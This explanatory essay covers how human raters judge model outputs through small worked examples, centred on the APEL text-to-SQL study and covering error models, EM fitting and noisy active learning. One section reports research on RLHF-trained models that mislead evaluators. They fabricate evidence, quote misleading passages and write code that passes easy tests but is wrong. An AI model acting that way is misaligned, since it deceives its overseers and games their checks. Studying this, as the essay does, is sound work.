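A rater's answer helps only if the rater can work out the right result, whatever form the question takes. The APEL students picked the right option for 72% of the questions, and Zhong and colleagues found that accuracy varied widely across students and subject areas. A tool can't do much about differences between people, but the students' mistakes and comments also point to problems with the questions.

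A rater must understand what is being requested, and the request should have only one reasonable reading. The example must have few rows and take little work to judge, and it should look realistic. The rater must also be able to judge the result without trusting the model.

### Knowing what the program should do

In *I Would Have Written My Code Differently*, Zi, Li and colleagues (2025) measured separately how well people know what a program should do and how well they read code. They recruited 32 students who had completed one introductory Python course and gave each student five tasks. In each task, the student read a function description written by another student, along with one worked example, and wrote down what the function should return for three inputs. The student then saw code written for the same problem by Code Llama, an open model from Meta, and wrote down what it would return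 for those inputs. Half of the programs were wrong, and the researchers warned participants that the code might contain bugs.

One problem was to reverse each word in a list and then sort the list. Given "was" and "dog", the function should return "god" and "saw". A faulty version reversed the words again after sorting them, so it would return "dog" and "was". Anyone who understands the description can work out the intended result, but working out the faulty one means following the code line by line, including `word[::-1]`, a common way to reverse a word in Python.

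Participants got all three intended results right in 59.3% of the 160 tasks, but got all three of the code's results right in only 32.5%. The numbers of tasks were:

| | Code's results right | Code's results wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended results right | 40 | 55 | 95 |
| Intended results wrong | 12 | 53 | 65 |
| Total | 52 | 108 | 160 |

The real gap is probably larger. When the code is correct, a participant can get its results right by repeating the intended ones, without reading the code. Participants tended to do this. At least once, 29 of the 32 gave the same result in both parts when the code returned something else. They also did much worse on faulty code, which is what a reviewer needs to catch, than on correct code.

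This result supports the idea that judging cases is easier than reading code, but the experiment doesn't exactly match the two ways of checking. Participants had to say what a program would return, whereas a reviewer only has to notice that it is wrong. Half of the participants reported seeing code that seemed wrong but whose output they couldn't predict, and 10 of those 16 could say exactly where the code departed from the description. They might have done better than 32.5% if they only had to accept or reject the code. On the other hand, they had all taken a Python course. Someone who had never seen Python would probably do much worse with the code but not much worse with the descriptions.

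The 59.3% is still low for a method that depends on people knowing the intended result. Participants had to write the outputs instead of choosing them, and they failed a task if even one of the three was wrong. The descriptions also caused trouble, because a description that is clear enough for a model can still confuse a person. Zi and colleagues had selected descriptions from which Code Llama wrote correct code at least 90% of the time, but only 26 of the 32 participants found them generally clear, while all 32 found the worked examples useful.

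Accuracy also varied with language background. Participants who grew up speaking only English got 88% of the intended results right, counting each output separately, compared with 82% for those who grew up with English and another language and 68% for those who grew up without English. The researchers found no such difference when participants predicted the code's results. For some raters, translating the request might therefore help more than finding a better example. The APEL study can't show how much translation would help, because all its requests were in English.

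### Requests with more than one reading

Some of the APEL students' mistakes came from requests that had no single right answer. One asked for the names of all properties that were "either houses or apartments with more than 1 room". Consider this table, made up for illustration:

| Property | Type | Rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Elm Cottage | house | 1 |
| Park View | apartment | 3 |
| Mill Lofts | apartment | 1 |

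If "with more than 1 room" applies only to apartments, the answer is Elm Cottage and Park View. If it applies to houses as well, the answer is Park View alone.

Choosing informative examples exposes this kind of ambiguity. If every house on a list has several rooms, both readings give the same result and a rater may never notice the ambiguity. But if the candidates include a query for each reading, the search program will look for a table with a one-room house, because the two queries give different results only on such a table. This is useful when the rater is the person who made the request, since they know what they meant, whereas a hired rater has to guess.

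APEL's error model treats this guess as evidence. Suppose the two queries start at 50% each and both readings are equally common. When choosing tables, APEL assumed that a rater picks the right one of two results 85% of the time, so the first answer raises one query's probability to 85%. The same rater will probably read the request the same way on a second table with a one-room house, which raises the probability to 97%. APEL then stops, although the query still has an even chance of being wrong.

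Another request was "Count the number of friends Kyle has," in a database that could contain two students named Kyle. If one Kyle has two friends and the other has three, a rater could answer 5, or 4 if the two Kyles share a friend, or give 2 and 3 separately. The training video said that people with the same name are different people, but that doesn't settle which Kyle the request means. Some students spent too long guessing what such requests meant. Zhong and colleagues suggest letting raters say how confident they are instead of making them choose a single option.

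The video prepared students for ambiguity by teaching them to report it and then make their best guess. One example requested players' full names sorted by birth date. Three of the options were acceptable because the request didn't specify whether to start with the oldest player or whether to put first and last names in one column. APEL updated the probabilities using students' guesses but not their reports of ambiguity. A "more than one of these could be right" option would have let it distinguish guesses from real preferences.

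### Work, not just size

APEL estimates how much work a table requires by counting its records. This works well enough for keeping out tables with thousands of rows, but it is a poor way to compare small ones. The following three questions could each use eight records:

| Question | What the rater has to do |
|---|---|
| What is the lowest of eight ages? | Look down one column |
| What is the average of eight nine-digit numbers? | Add eight long numbers and divide the total |
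| Which battles lost no ships in the English Channel? | Find the battles that did lose a ship there, then list all the others |

Students had to work out averages like the one in the second question. They could use a calculator, but they had only four minutes, and some said the heavy arithmetic took a lot of mental energy. Zhong and colleagues suggest letting raters look through all the questions and do the easier ones first.

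The question about in which battles no ships were lost comes from the training video. One table lists the battles and another lists the ships lost in them. A battle with no lost ships doesn't appear in the second table, so the rater has to notice that it is missing. The video also warned that people very often overlook the word "no" and choose the battles in which a ship was lost. The interface made such questions easier by highlighting matching values in different tables and letting students merge linked tables, but neither feature would stop someone from overlooking the word "no".

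The search for small tables can still leave difficult arithmetic, because it deletes rows without changing the numbers in the rows that remain. For example, a table containing 20 and 10 distinguishes a query that adds two numbers from one that picks the larger, and so does a table containing 170,115 and 50,456. Both tables have two records and the same information gain, so the search doesn't favor the one with easier numbers.

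The answer options also affect how much work the rater has to do. An average always lies between the lowest and highest numbers, so if the only alternative is the total, a rater can pick the average without calculating. If the alternative is the average of seven of the eight numbers, this shortcut doesn't work. Zhong and colleagues note that a better measure of effort would account for such shortcuts and for the time spent finding an answer in a long list of options. They propose fitting the measure to how long raters take on each question.

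They also expect a question to take less effort if it follows another about the same request or table, because the rater has less to read. It might therefore be better to ask about several requests in a row using one table, even if a new table would be slightly more informative for each request.

Even easy questions become tiring in large numbers. Some students found the work boring and said they wouldn't want to do it again. That is a problem for a project that needs thousands of labels from the same people, although the complaints don't show that bored students made more mistakes. Someone answering two questions about their own request is much less likely to get bored.

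### Tables that could exist

A short table with easy numbers can still be impossible to judge if its contents contradict each other. This is a simplified version of the table with conflicting ages and birth dates that APEL found:

| Name | Born | Age |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2003 | 19 |
| Ben | 2007 | 23 |

If a table gives Ana the lower age but Ben the later date of birth, "Who is the youngest person?" has no right answer, and a rater's answer shows little more than which column they looked at first. The table still scores well for information gain if one probable query uses the ages and another uses the birth dates. On accurate data, the two queries would always return the same person, apart from ties, so either would do. But the search program treats them as different, and only a table with wrong data can distinguish them. Information gain therefore favours impossible tables unless other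 rules exclude them.

Other odd tables do have a right answer if the rater accepts the table as fiction. Students in the APEL study were asked in a training video to do this, and to pretend that any country missing from a table didn't exist. They can learn this, but it means setting aside the knowledge of the subject that often makes a non-expert's judgement valuable. Untrained raters may not manage it. Pasupat and Liang's crowd workers sometimes gave wrong answers because the data included people who died before they were born, which the workers had no reason to expect.

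A table can be unusual but still possible. The cat-and-dog example has two students named Alice, which is unlikely but easy for a rater to picture.

Odd inputs were less of a concern in early research on learning from questions. *Constructing Hidden Units using Examples and Queries* (Baum and Lang, 1990) presented a neural network training method that could request the correct output for inputs it selected. The method learned some very complicated functions, including randomly generated networks with 200 hidden units. Such functions have an output for any input, but a person may have no answer for an input that doesn't look like anything they know.

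Another problem with constructed inputs is that they can be very informative and still have little to do with the inputs that matter, as Freund, Seung and colleagues describe in *Information, prediction, and query by committee*. Suppose a player has to guess two hidden numbers but asks only about one of them. Every answer can yield a full bit of information, yet the player learns nothing about the other number.

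Freund and colleagues' solution is to take inputs at random from the real supply and ask only about those on which two randomly chosen hypotheses disagree. In the guessing game, this yields about 0.84 bits per question, close to the maximum of one bit. They assumed that every answer was correct and did not study human raters, but real inputs have the further advantage of looking familiar to people. The method is harder to apply to database queries, because a complete real database is usually too large to show anyone.

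### Judging without trusting the model

A rater can find the youngest person in a table without relying on a model's claims. For other kinds of output, raters often see the model's answer together with an argument for it, and two sets of experiments show that judgments made this way can be very unreliable.

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave people difficult two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Participants knew that the model helping them was usually but not always right. In the first study, 192 people each answered four questions, discussed them with GPT-3.5 and then answered again. Their accuracy rose from about 55% to 71%, but GPT-3.5 alone had scored 75%, so they would have done better to accept all its answers.

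Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. They scored 73%, compared with 69% for the others, but the difference in improvement was not statistically significant. They did better on the questions the model had got wrong. This suggests that seeing the alternatives side by side protects people somewhat from a wrong answer, although the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance.

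In 72 cases, a participant chose the right answer even though GPT-3.5 had originally given the wrong one. In 40 of them, the participant had caught the model contradicting itself or had pieced the answer together from several replies. In another 20, GPT-3.5 had given the right answer during the conversation. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions wouldn't work against a model that was wrong but consistent.

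In the second study, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. They read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes per question researching it online. One group also received suggestions from GPT-4 about what to look up. That group scored 73% and the other scored 74%. Accepting GPT-4's answer every time would have scored 75%, so the research did not make people more accurate than the model they were checking.

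After researching the questions, participants became more confident in GPT-4's answers, even when those answers were wrong. This also happened among those who earned a $15 bonus for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute it to confirmation bias, in which people who found support for any of the model's claims became more confident in its conclusion. That is plausible, but some questions might have misled anyone who researched them online.

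A comparison with people who had not seen GPT-4's answers would help to settle this, but only ten people worked without AI. They also averaged 73%. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people in the main study, while two others scored 58% and 50%. The group was too small, and not randomly assigned, to show whether people do better without the model's answer. Both models are now old, and people would have even more reason to defer to a more accurate one, so the problem may well have grown.

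Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied what happens when developers train a model to earn human approval. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) They tested two small models, one answering questions about long passages and the other writing programs. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer and ten minutes to judge a program. After training, the models were barely more accurate, but people approved of their outputs more often, including the wrong ones:

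| Task | Wrong outputs accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, with a reward based on judgements of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, with a reward based on general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The question-answering models became better at defending wrong answers. They made up more convincing evidence, chose misleading passages from the text, and contradicted themselves less. The programs became harder to read, so the ten evaluators, students with Python experience, had to rely more on tests they wrote themselves.

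These tests often failed to expose the errors. Before training, a wrong program typically failed the evaluator's first test, but after training, wrong programs could pass all three to five tests. In one case, only the trained model's program passed every test the evaluators wrote, even though it passed just 26.8% of the full set of tests, compared with 58.3% for the untrained model's program.

The training method partly explains this result. Wen and colleagues had noticed that evaluators wrote only 2.4 tests per program on average, all of them simple, so they imitated human approval by rewarding the model for passing the two easiest tests. The model predictably learned to pass easy tests. More worryingly, the evaluators could test anything they liked and spent slightly more time on the trained model's programs, yet they still accepted almost half of the wrong programs. When the researchers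 instead rewarded fully correct outputs, the models misled people far less often.

The percentages may differ for today's much stronger models, but the risk remains wherever developers reward a model for passing a check that is easier than the task.

### Which of these failures could small cases prevent?

Wen and colleagues mention generated test cases as one way to help evaluators, and note that most research on such aids has not tested them on misleading errors. We can therefore only infer whether small cases would help with these errors.

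Examples should help most against persuasive arguments and unreadable code, because the rater sees neither. They should also make it harder to defer to the model. APEL showed the results in random order and didn't indicate which one was most likely according to the model, so the rater had no recommendation to follow. An accept-or-reject question makes deferring easier because it shows a single proposed result.

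Searching small cases might also solve part of the problem with easy tests. People tend to write tests that most programs pass, whereas a search program looks for inputs on which the candidates give different results. If the candidates include both a correct program and a wrong one that passes every obvious test, the search may find an input that separates them. But a model trained to pass small tests might produce only candidates that agree on every small input, and then no small example would reveal the error.

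Even when a case is small, a rater can misread the request, guess at an ambiguous one or get tired of adding numbers. Small cases also don't remove the need to know the subject. A rater judging a contract dispute still has to know contract law, even if the dispute is reduced to three sentences.

The protection also depends on where the examples come from. APEL's search program builds its tables mostly from values in an existing database, and ordinary software runs the queries. If a language model writes the examples, or describes the candidates' behaviour in words, its mistakes can affect what the rater sees, so the rater is partly trusting a model again.

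## How are raters' wrong answers dealt with?

If the program eliminates every candidate that is inconsistent with a rater's answer, one wrong answer permanently removes the correct candidate, and the chance of this grows with every question. A rater who picks the right one of two results 85% of the time will answer three such questions in a row correctly only 61% of the time.

Reweighting by Bayes' rule only lowers a candidate's probability. Take again the four queries for "How old is the youngest person?", of which A is correct. Suppose the rater picks the wrong result on table Y, which separates A and D from B and C. The rater then answers correctly on table Z, where A and B each give their own result and C and D share one, and on table X, which separates A from the rest. If the program assumes that raters guess three times in ten, the probabilities (in %) change as follows:

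| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any answer | 40 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| After the wrong answer on Y | 12 | 51 | 34 | 3 |
| After the right answer on Z | 52 | 28 | 18 | 2 |
| After the right answer on X | 86 | 8 | 5 | under 1 |

Query A leads again after one correct answer. Elimination would have kept only B and C after table Y. Neither returns the right result on table Z, so the rater's correct answer there would have eliminated them too, leaving no candidates.

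### APEL's two error models

How far an answer should move the probabilities depends on how often the rater is wrong. Zhong and colleagues assumed that a rater either knows the right result or guesses. If g is the probability of guessing and k is the number of options, then

$$P(a \mid c, x) = (1-g)\,\mathbf{1}[a = c(x)] + \frac{g}{k}$$

Here c(x) is the result of candidate c on example x, and the bracket is 1 if the rater picks that result and 0 otherwise. While tables are being chosen, g is set to 0.3 for every rater.

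Once they had all the answers, they replaced this fixed value with one that depended on the student r and the subject area d:

$$g = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b + \alpha_r + \beta_d)}}$$

The overall level of guessing is set by b, while $\alpha_r$ is higher for students who guess more and $\beta_d$ is higher for subject areas that cause more guessing. As a made-up example, b = −0.85 gives a guessing rate of 30% when $\alpha_r$ and $\beta_d$ are both 0. A careful student with $\alpha_r$ = −1 would guess 14% of the time, but that would rise to 30% in a difficult subject area with $\beta_d$ = 1.

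### Fitting error rates without an answer key

Estimating these numbers looks circular. Measuring a rater's errors requires the right answers, but finding the right answers requires some idea of which raters to trust. *Expectation-maximisation*, or EM, gets round this by alternating between the two:

1. Start with the seed model's priors and the same guessing rate for everyone.
2. For each request, use the current guessing rates to calculate the posterior of every candidate from all the raters' answers.
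3. Treat these posteriors as a provisional answer key. An answer that agrees with a candidate at 85% counts as 0.85 of a right answer.
4. Choose new guessing rates that make the observed answers as probable as possible under this key.
5. Return to step 2 until the numbers stop changing.

Each round raises the probability that the model assigns to the answers people actually gave, or leaves it unchanged. For one request with answers $a_1, \dots, a_T$ on examples $x_1, \dots, x_T$, the logarithm of this probability is

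$$\log \sum_c P(c) \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(a_t \mid c, x_t)$$

and the fitting maximises its sum over all requests. Zhong and colleagues describe EM as one way to do this.

The fitted rates determine how much each answer counts. Suppose one rater turns out to be right 85% of the time on two-way questions and four others only 60% of the time. If all four disagree with the first, the first rater's answer still narrowly wins, whereas it would lose a majority vote. The first rater's odds of 0.85 to 0.15 are about 5.7, while the other four raters' odds of 0.6 to 0.4 multiply to about 5.1.

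The method comes from medicine, where Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate individual error rates for entries in patient records when the true answer is unavailable. They called EM a "slow but sure" way to do this. *A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods for Crowdsourcing Quality* (2018) explains that their model gives every worker a *confusion matrix*, a table of how often the worker gives each answer for each true answer. It also notes that EM finds only locally optimal estimates, so a poor starting point can lead to a poor fit.

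A confusion matrix would not suit APEL, because the options change with every table. A tendency to answer 23 when the truth is 19 is irrelevant to a table with different ages. APEL's model is closer to what the survey calls the *one-coin* version, in which a worker's error rate doesn't depend on the true answer. APEL adds a term for the subject area and starts from a language model's priors.

### What the pooled answers gained

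The fitted model was only moderately good at predicting which of the students' answers were right. Given one right answer and one wrong one, it rated the right one as more likely to be correct about 68% of the time, against 50% by chance. Its mean squared error was 0.185, compared with 0.20 for always predicting the students' true average of 72%, a figure the fitted model didn't have.

Combining all the students' answers with these error rates selected more correct queries than elimination based on one random student per request. By difficulty, the percentages were:

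| | Easy | Medium | Hard | Extra hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One student, elimination | 75 | 71 | 65 | 49 | 67 |
| All students, fitted error rates | 83 | 80 | 73 | 47 | 75 |

The overall gain of eight points has at least two possible causes, because the second method used more answers and also treated them more carefully. Reweighting a single student's answers, or taking a plain majority vote, would have shown how much each change contributed, but Zhong and colleagues report neither. There was no gain on extra-hard requests, perhaps by chance or because several students misunderstood the same requests.

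### When an easier question is worth more

Error rates also affect which table the program should show. Return to the priors of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and suppose that table Y needs only a glance while table Z needs so much work that raters guess 70% of the time:

| Table | Results | Gain, perfect rater | Guessing rate | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y | 2 | 1.00 bit | 30% | 0.39 bits |
| Z | 3 | 1.57 bits | 70% | 0.12 bits |

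With these raters, one answer about Y tells the program more than three answers about Z.

APEL assumed 30% guessing everywhere when it chose tables, so it would still choose Z. Its fitted model would not have helped either, because the student and the subject area are the same for every table the program might show for one request. Choosing the easier table would require an error rate that depends on the table. Zhong and colleagues suggest estimating error rates for different types of question and input, but did not try it.

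The time raters take matters as well as their accuracy. If raters guess 30% of the time on both tables but need 20 seconds for Y and 60 for Z, then Y yields about 1.2 bits per minute and Z about 0.7.

### Asking easy questions

Robotics researchers have tested a similar idea with people. In *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019), a robot learns a user's *reward function*, a formula that scores how good a movement is, by showing the user two possible movements and having them pick the better one. If the robot is learning how fast it should move, and any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is equally likely, a question about 4.9 versus 5.1 splits the possibilities in half, but nobody can see the difference, so the answer is close to a coin toss.

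Their error model expresses this directly. The probability that a user picks movement 1 over movement 2, when their rewards are $R_1$ and $R_2$, is

$$\frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}$$

The user has a 52% chance of picking the better movement when its reward is 0.1 higher, and a 95% chance when it is 3 higher. With such a model, ordinary information gain favours easy questions without any extra rule, because it subtracts the uncertainty from the user's indecision.

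An older method, *volume removal*, lacks this subtraction. It picks the question whose answer should remove the most probability from the possible reward functions, before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. Bıyık and colleagues prove that a question comparing two identical movements gets the best possible score. Either answer halves the probability of every reward function, so rescaling restores the original probabilities and the robot learns nothing. The method had worked in practice only because the search usually got stuck on some other question before reaching one like this.

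In the user study, 15 people answered questions about a simulated car and a simulated robot that tosses objects into baskets, and 12 answered questions about a real robot arm. Each person got 15 questions from each method, in random order. They rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three settings (p < 0.005). In both simulations, they also said less often that they couldn't tell the options apart, and they preferred the behaviour learned from the information-gain questions.

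The study could not count wrong answers because the participants were judging their own preferences. Simulated users made fewer mistakes with information gain, especially on early questions. But the simulation drew its answers from the same error model that chose the questions, and Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that the approach is only as good as that model. Their model would also fit database questions badly, because two sums can be far apart and still take a rater several minutes to work out.

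Bıyık and colleagues subtract a penalty for effort from each question's information gain. The robot should stop asking when even the best question has a negative net value. They prove that stopping there is optimal, because later answers bring diminishing returns. The proof assumes that, given the user's preferences, the answers are independent of one another.

### Choosing the rater

A tool with several raters can also choose whom to ask. In *Active Learning from Crowds*, Yan, Rosales and colleagues (2011) trained a classifier on labels from several people while using EM to estimate how each person's accuracy varied with the item. Their method looks for an item whose predicted label is uncertain but which someone can label confidently, then asks that person.

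To illustrate the method, they divided an astronomical dataset into three regions and simulated three labellers, each right 80% of the time in one region and 55% elsewhere. After 600 rounds, the method had never selected one of the three. That labeller's region was far from the boundary between the two classes, so expertise there did not help. On 1,000 sentences from scientific papers, each labelled by five real people, the method learned faster than a majority vote or random choice of sentences.

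For database queries, this would mean sending a question about football leagues to someone who follows football. Zhong and colleagues propose scoring every combination of request, table and rater by information per unit of effort, and stopping when no combination scores high enough. However, APEL's fitted model is too simple to match questions to raters' expertise. It adds a number for the student to a number for the subject area, so it could identify the best student overall but ranks the students in the same order in every area.

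*Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) warns that the rater with the best estimated accuracy so far may not be the best one to ask. Someone who has answered only three questions, all correctly, may have been lucky, and a tool that always asks that person gathers no evidence about how good the others are.

### What theory says about greedy choice

Choosing the question with the highest gain works well with unreliable answers in some settings. One example is guessing a hidden number when each reply of "higher" or "lower" is wrong with a fixed probability. The player should always ask about the number that splits the current probability in half. *Deterministic and Probabilistic Binary Search in Graphs* (2015) reports a proof that this reduces entropy as much as possible, and credits Robert Nowak with the first algorithm for a more general noisy search. Nowak's *The Geometry of Generalized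 Binary Search* (2009) also cites the single-logarithm guarantee for greedy splitting when answers are error-free.

There is no such guarantee in general when answers are unreliable. *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations* (Golovin, Krause and Ray, 2010) gives a case in which the greedy choice does very badly. Put roughly in terms of raters, there are 1,024 equally likely candidates, and ten yes/no questions that each split them in half would identify the correct one. But there is a 50% chance that the rater has misunderstood the instructions and is giving the opposite answer to all ten. One check question with a known right answer would show whether this has happened.

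The answer to the check question doesn't depend on which candidate is correct, so its information gain is zero. Each halving question also has zero gain until the rater has answered the check, because "yes" is equally likely whichever candidate is correct. The only questions with any gain are those about a single candidate, which this rater always answers correctly. The greedy rule therefore goes through the candidates one at a time and needs about 512 questions on average, whereas starting with the check and then halving takes 11.

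Measuring information about the rater as well as the candidates would solve this case, but in other cases it wastes questions on details that don't affect which candidate is correct. Golovin and colleagues propose a different score, EC². It combines each candidate with each way the rater might behave, and links every two combinations that have different candidates. A link's weight is the product of the two combinations' probabilities, and an answer cuts the link if it rules out either combination. The rule picks the question expected to cut the most weight. In the example, the check question cuts three quarters of the weight.

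The stated guarantee is that EC² costs at most $2\ln(1/p)+1$ times as much as the best plan, where p is the probability of the least likely combination. EC² allows questions with different costs and mistakes that depend on one another. The proof uses a general theorem by Golovin and Krause whose original argument contained an error, so the exact factor is uncertain. The guarantee also covers only reaching the choice one would make after asking every available question, and that choice may still be wrong. *Near-optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Correlated and Noisy Tests* (2016) also notes that noisy answers can leave some chance of error even after every test.

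Extreme cases like this may be rare. Golovin and colleagues also simulated people choosing between gambles and tried to identify which of four economic theories described each person. A fast approximation of EC² beat information gain when the theories' parameters were fixed, but information gain did slightly better when the parameters were uncertain. Both beat random questions. With fixed parameters, the rule of eliminating as much probability as possible did worse than random questions.

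### When raters make the same mistake

Pooling assumes that raters' mistakes are independent once the correct candidate is known. If they are, adding raters quickly improves accuracy, and *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) proves that the error rate of Dawid and Skene's method is exponentially small. But raters can misread a request in the same way, for instance by all overlooking the word "no".

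Suppose that every rater is right 85% of the time on two-way questions. The 15% of errors could be independent slips, or they could come from requests that everyone misreads. In a mixed case, everyone misreads 10% of the requests and makes independent slips on the others. A majority vote would be right this often:

| Raters | Independent slips | Mixed | Shared misreadings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 85% | 85% |
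| 3 | 94% | 89% | 85% |
| 5 | 97% | 90% | 85% |

In the mixed case, pooled accuracy can't exceed 90%, however many raters there are. Individual accuracy is the same in all three columns, so we can't use it to predict how much pooling will help.

The error model also becomes too confident. If three raters agree on one of two equally likely candidates, a model that assumes independent slips gives that candidate a probability of 99.5%. In the mixed case the true probability is about 88%, below the 90% threshold at which APEL stops querying raters.

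Fitting the error rates with EM can make this worse because, as Zhong and colleagues note, their model predicts fewer errors for students who tend to agree with the other students and with Codex. A student who reads a request correctly when everyone else misreads it is therefore estimated to be less reliable. If the seed model misreads the request in the same way, its prior adds to the error.

The independence assumption is still common. Yan and colleagues made it for human labellers. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) made it when combining labels from two language models, which may well share more mistakes than two people would. That study started the fitting from 400 labels by people, so its estimates are not based only on the models' agreement with each other.

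Zhong and colleagues suggest a richer model in which a rater who makes a mistake on one table is more likely to make a similar mistake on the next. This would cover one person misreading a request twice. To cover several people misreading it in the same way, the model would need to assign a probability to the misreading itself. More answers to the same question would then raise confidence less, and there would be a reason for the tool to reword the request or ask the person who wrote it.

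## Which errors can the examples not reveal?

In the APEL study, a quarter of the selected queries were still wrong after reweighting. For 12% of the requests, none of Codex's 16 candidates was correct. For another 13%, the list contained a correct query but APEL selected a different one. By difficulty, the percentages of requests were:

| | Easy | Medium | Hard | Extra hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
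| No correct candidate | 9 | 9 | 8 | 31 | 12 |
| Correct candidate not selected | 8 | 11 | 19 | 22 | 13 |
| Correct query selected | 83 | 80 | 73 | 47 | 75 |

Better questions and more careful raters can only reduce the losses from choosing the wrong candidate. On extra-hard requests, the lack of a correct candidate caused greater losses, and a longer list would not have helped much. Measured against Spider's original labels, Codex's top 4 queries included a correct one for 89% of requests, its top 16 for 94% and its top 32 for 95%.

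With a simulated rater, APEL reached 91% accuracy, three points below the 94% maximum that its candidate queries allowed. The simulated rater answered every question correctly, so this loss came from tables that did not separate the right query from a wrong one within three questions. The two experiments used different reference labels, but the smaller loss with a simulated rater suggests that raters' mistakes and ambiguous requests caused most of the 13-point loss in the human study.

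### When every candidate is wrong

If the candidates are all wrong but differ from one another, the rater may notice that none of the results is right. Whether this happens depends on the table. Suppose that the list for "How old is the youngest person?" contains only query B, which returns the age of the oldest member, and query C, which returns the age of the newest. Here are two possible tables:

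| Ages, in order of joining | Query B | Query C | Rater's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40, 30, 19 | 40 | 19 | 19 |
| 40, 19, 30 | 40 | 30 | none of these |

With the first table, a correct answer leads APEL to select the wrong query, C. The second table reveals the error. But if B and C are equally likely, both tables have an expected information gain of one bit, so the search program has no basis for choosing the second over the first.

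A "none of these" answer also provides little information under APEL's error model. Every candidate whose result is among the options gives that answer the same small probability, the chance of a random guess, so their relative probabilities don't change. Students who chose this option were asked what answer they had in mind, but their replies were used to study the dataset, not to update the candidates.

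One remedy would be to add an entry to the list that stands for "the correct query is missing". Suppose that it starts at 12%, that each question offers two results plus "none of these", and that raters guess 30% of the time. One "none of these" raises the entry to 52%, and a second raises it to 90%. At that point the tool should generate new candidates instead of asking about the old ones. (This assumes that the missing query's result is never among the options, which is false for the first table above.)

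If all the candidates make the same mistake, they give the same result on every table. No example can distinguish them, so the rater gets no question and the error goes undetected.

Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation*, measured how often comparing the outputs of Python programs fails to reveal errors. They sampled ten programs per task from each of 16 models on MBPP and HumanEval, and checked whether the programs ever gave different outputs for the same input. Among tasks where at least one program was wrong, the programs disagreed on 69% in MBPP and 66% in HumanEval. They showed no disagreement on the remaining third. Sampling 50 programs instead of ten raised the detection rate by only eight percentage points.

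This method produced no false alarms, because two programs that give different outputs for the same input can't both be right. If two sampled programs disagree on 10% of inputs, their average error rate must be at least 5%. If they never disagree, the minimum is zero, but both could still be wrong. The argument assumes that each input has a single right output. When a request is ambiguous, two programs can differ while both follow a reasonable reading of it.

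### A request that no query can answer

For the Spider request "Which recording company was founded the earliest?", the database gave founding years only for orchestras. A simplified version might look like this:

| Orchestra | Founded | Recording company |
|---|---|---|
| Harbour Philharmonic | 1882 | Bright Records |
| Valley Symphony | 1925 | Crown Records |

Spider's query would return Bright Records, although that company may be much younger than Crown Records.

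Suppose a seed model produces this query and another that differs only in how it handles ties. The search program will then look for a table with two orchestras founded in the same year. The rater must choose between "Bright Records" and "Bright Records and Crown Records", and may focus on the tie and not notice that the years are when the orchestras were founded.

A rater who does notice can choose "none of these", but that answer doesn't show whether the query or the information is missing. The tool can sample more candidates if the query is missing, but this won't help if the information is missing. In that case, the tool should notify the person who made the request.

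An empty result can be correct. APEL's training video included a request for a battle in which two named ships were lost. One of the ships was not in the table, so the right choice was "no result found". A tool therefore needs separate options for an empty result, a result that isn't listed and a question that the data can't answer.

### Agreement on a finite number of cases

Two queries that APEL merged because they agreed on 1,000 random databases may still differ on another. If they differ on a share ε of random databases, the chance that n of them all miss the difference is $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. To keep this chance below δ, the number of databases must be at least

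$$n = \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-\varepsilon)}$$

Valentin and colleagues use the same formula for disagreement between sampled programs. For δ = 5%, 1,000 databases are enough to rule out differences that appear on more than about 0.3% of random databases, and 2,995 are needed to rule out differences that appear on more than 0.1%. Neither bound is much use for predicting differences on the user's own database, which may contain the rare case that the random ones lacked. The older tools in the Socrates experiments failed for a similar reason.

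*Formal equivalence checking* replaces sampling with logical reasoning about all inputs of a certain kind. *SpotIt* (2025) applies it to text-to-SQL evaluation. It checks whether two queries return the same results on every database with at most K rows per table, whatever values those rows contain. If the results differ on any such database, the method is guaranteed to find one that shows the difference. *SpotIt* gives examples in which a model's query matched the reference query on BIRD's official test database but not on the database the method constructed. In one example, the mistake was in the reference query. *VeriEQL* (2024) performs the same kind of check but considers only databases that follow their own rules, such as that two people can't share an ID number.

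The row limit matters because no procedure can decide equivalence for every pair of SQL queries on databases of any size. Suppose one candidate lists all members and another lists at most 100. They agree on every table with up to 100 rows, so a check limited to 20 rows finds no difference. A table that reveals the difference needs at least 101 rows, far more than APEL's limit of 30 and more than most raters would want to read.

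Two equivalent queries can also both be wrong. A proof that a program is correct needs a *specification*, a precise statement of what the program should do, and the specification can be wrong too. In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri (2026) describes a specification for a program that finds the elements two lists share. It required every element of the result to appear in both lists, with no repeats. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but a program that always returned an empty list would have satisfied it. Lahiri argues that only the user can say whether a specification is right.

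### What results never show

Examples can't distinguish between programs that always return the same results. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that APEL identifies only what a query returns, so choosing among equivalent queries may require other criteria, such as efficiency or readability. A query that compares each row with every row in the table makes 64 comparisons on eight rows, which takes no noticeable time, but a trillion on a million rows. Readability matters to whoever maintains the query, but the rater can't judge it because they never see the query.

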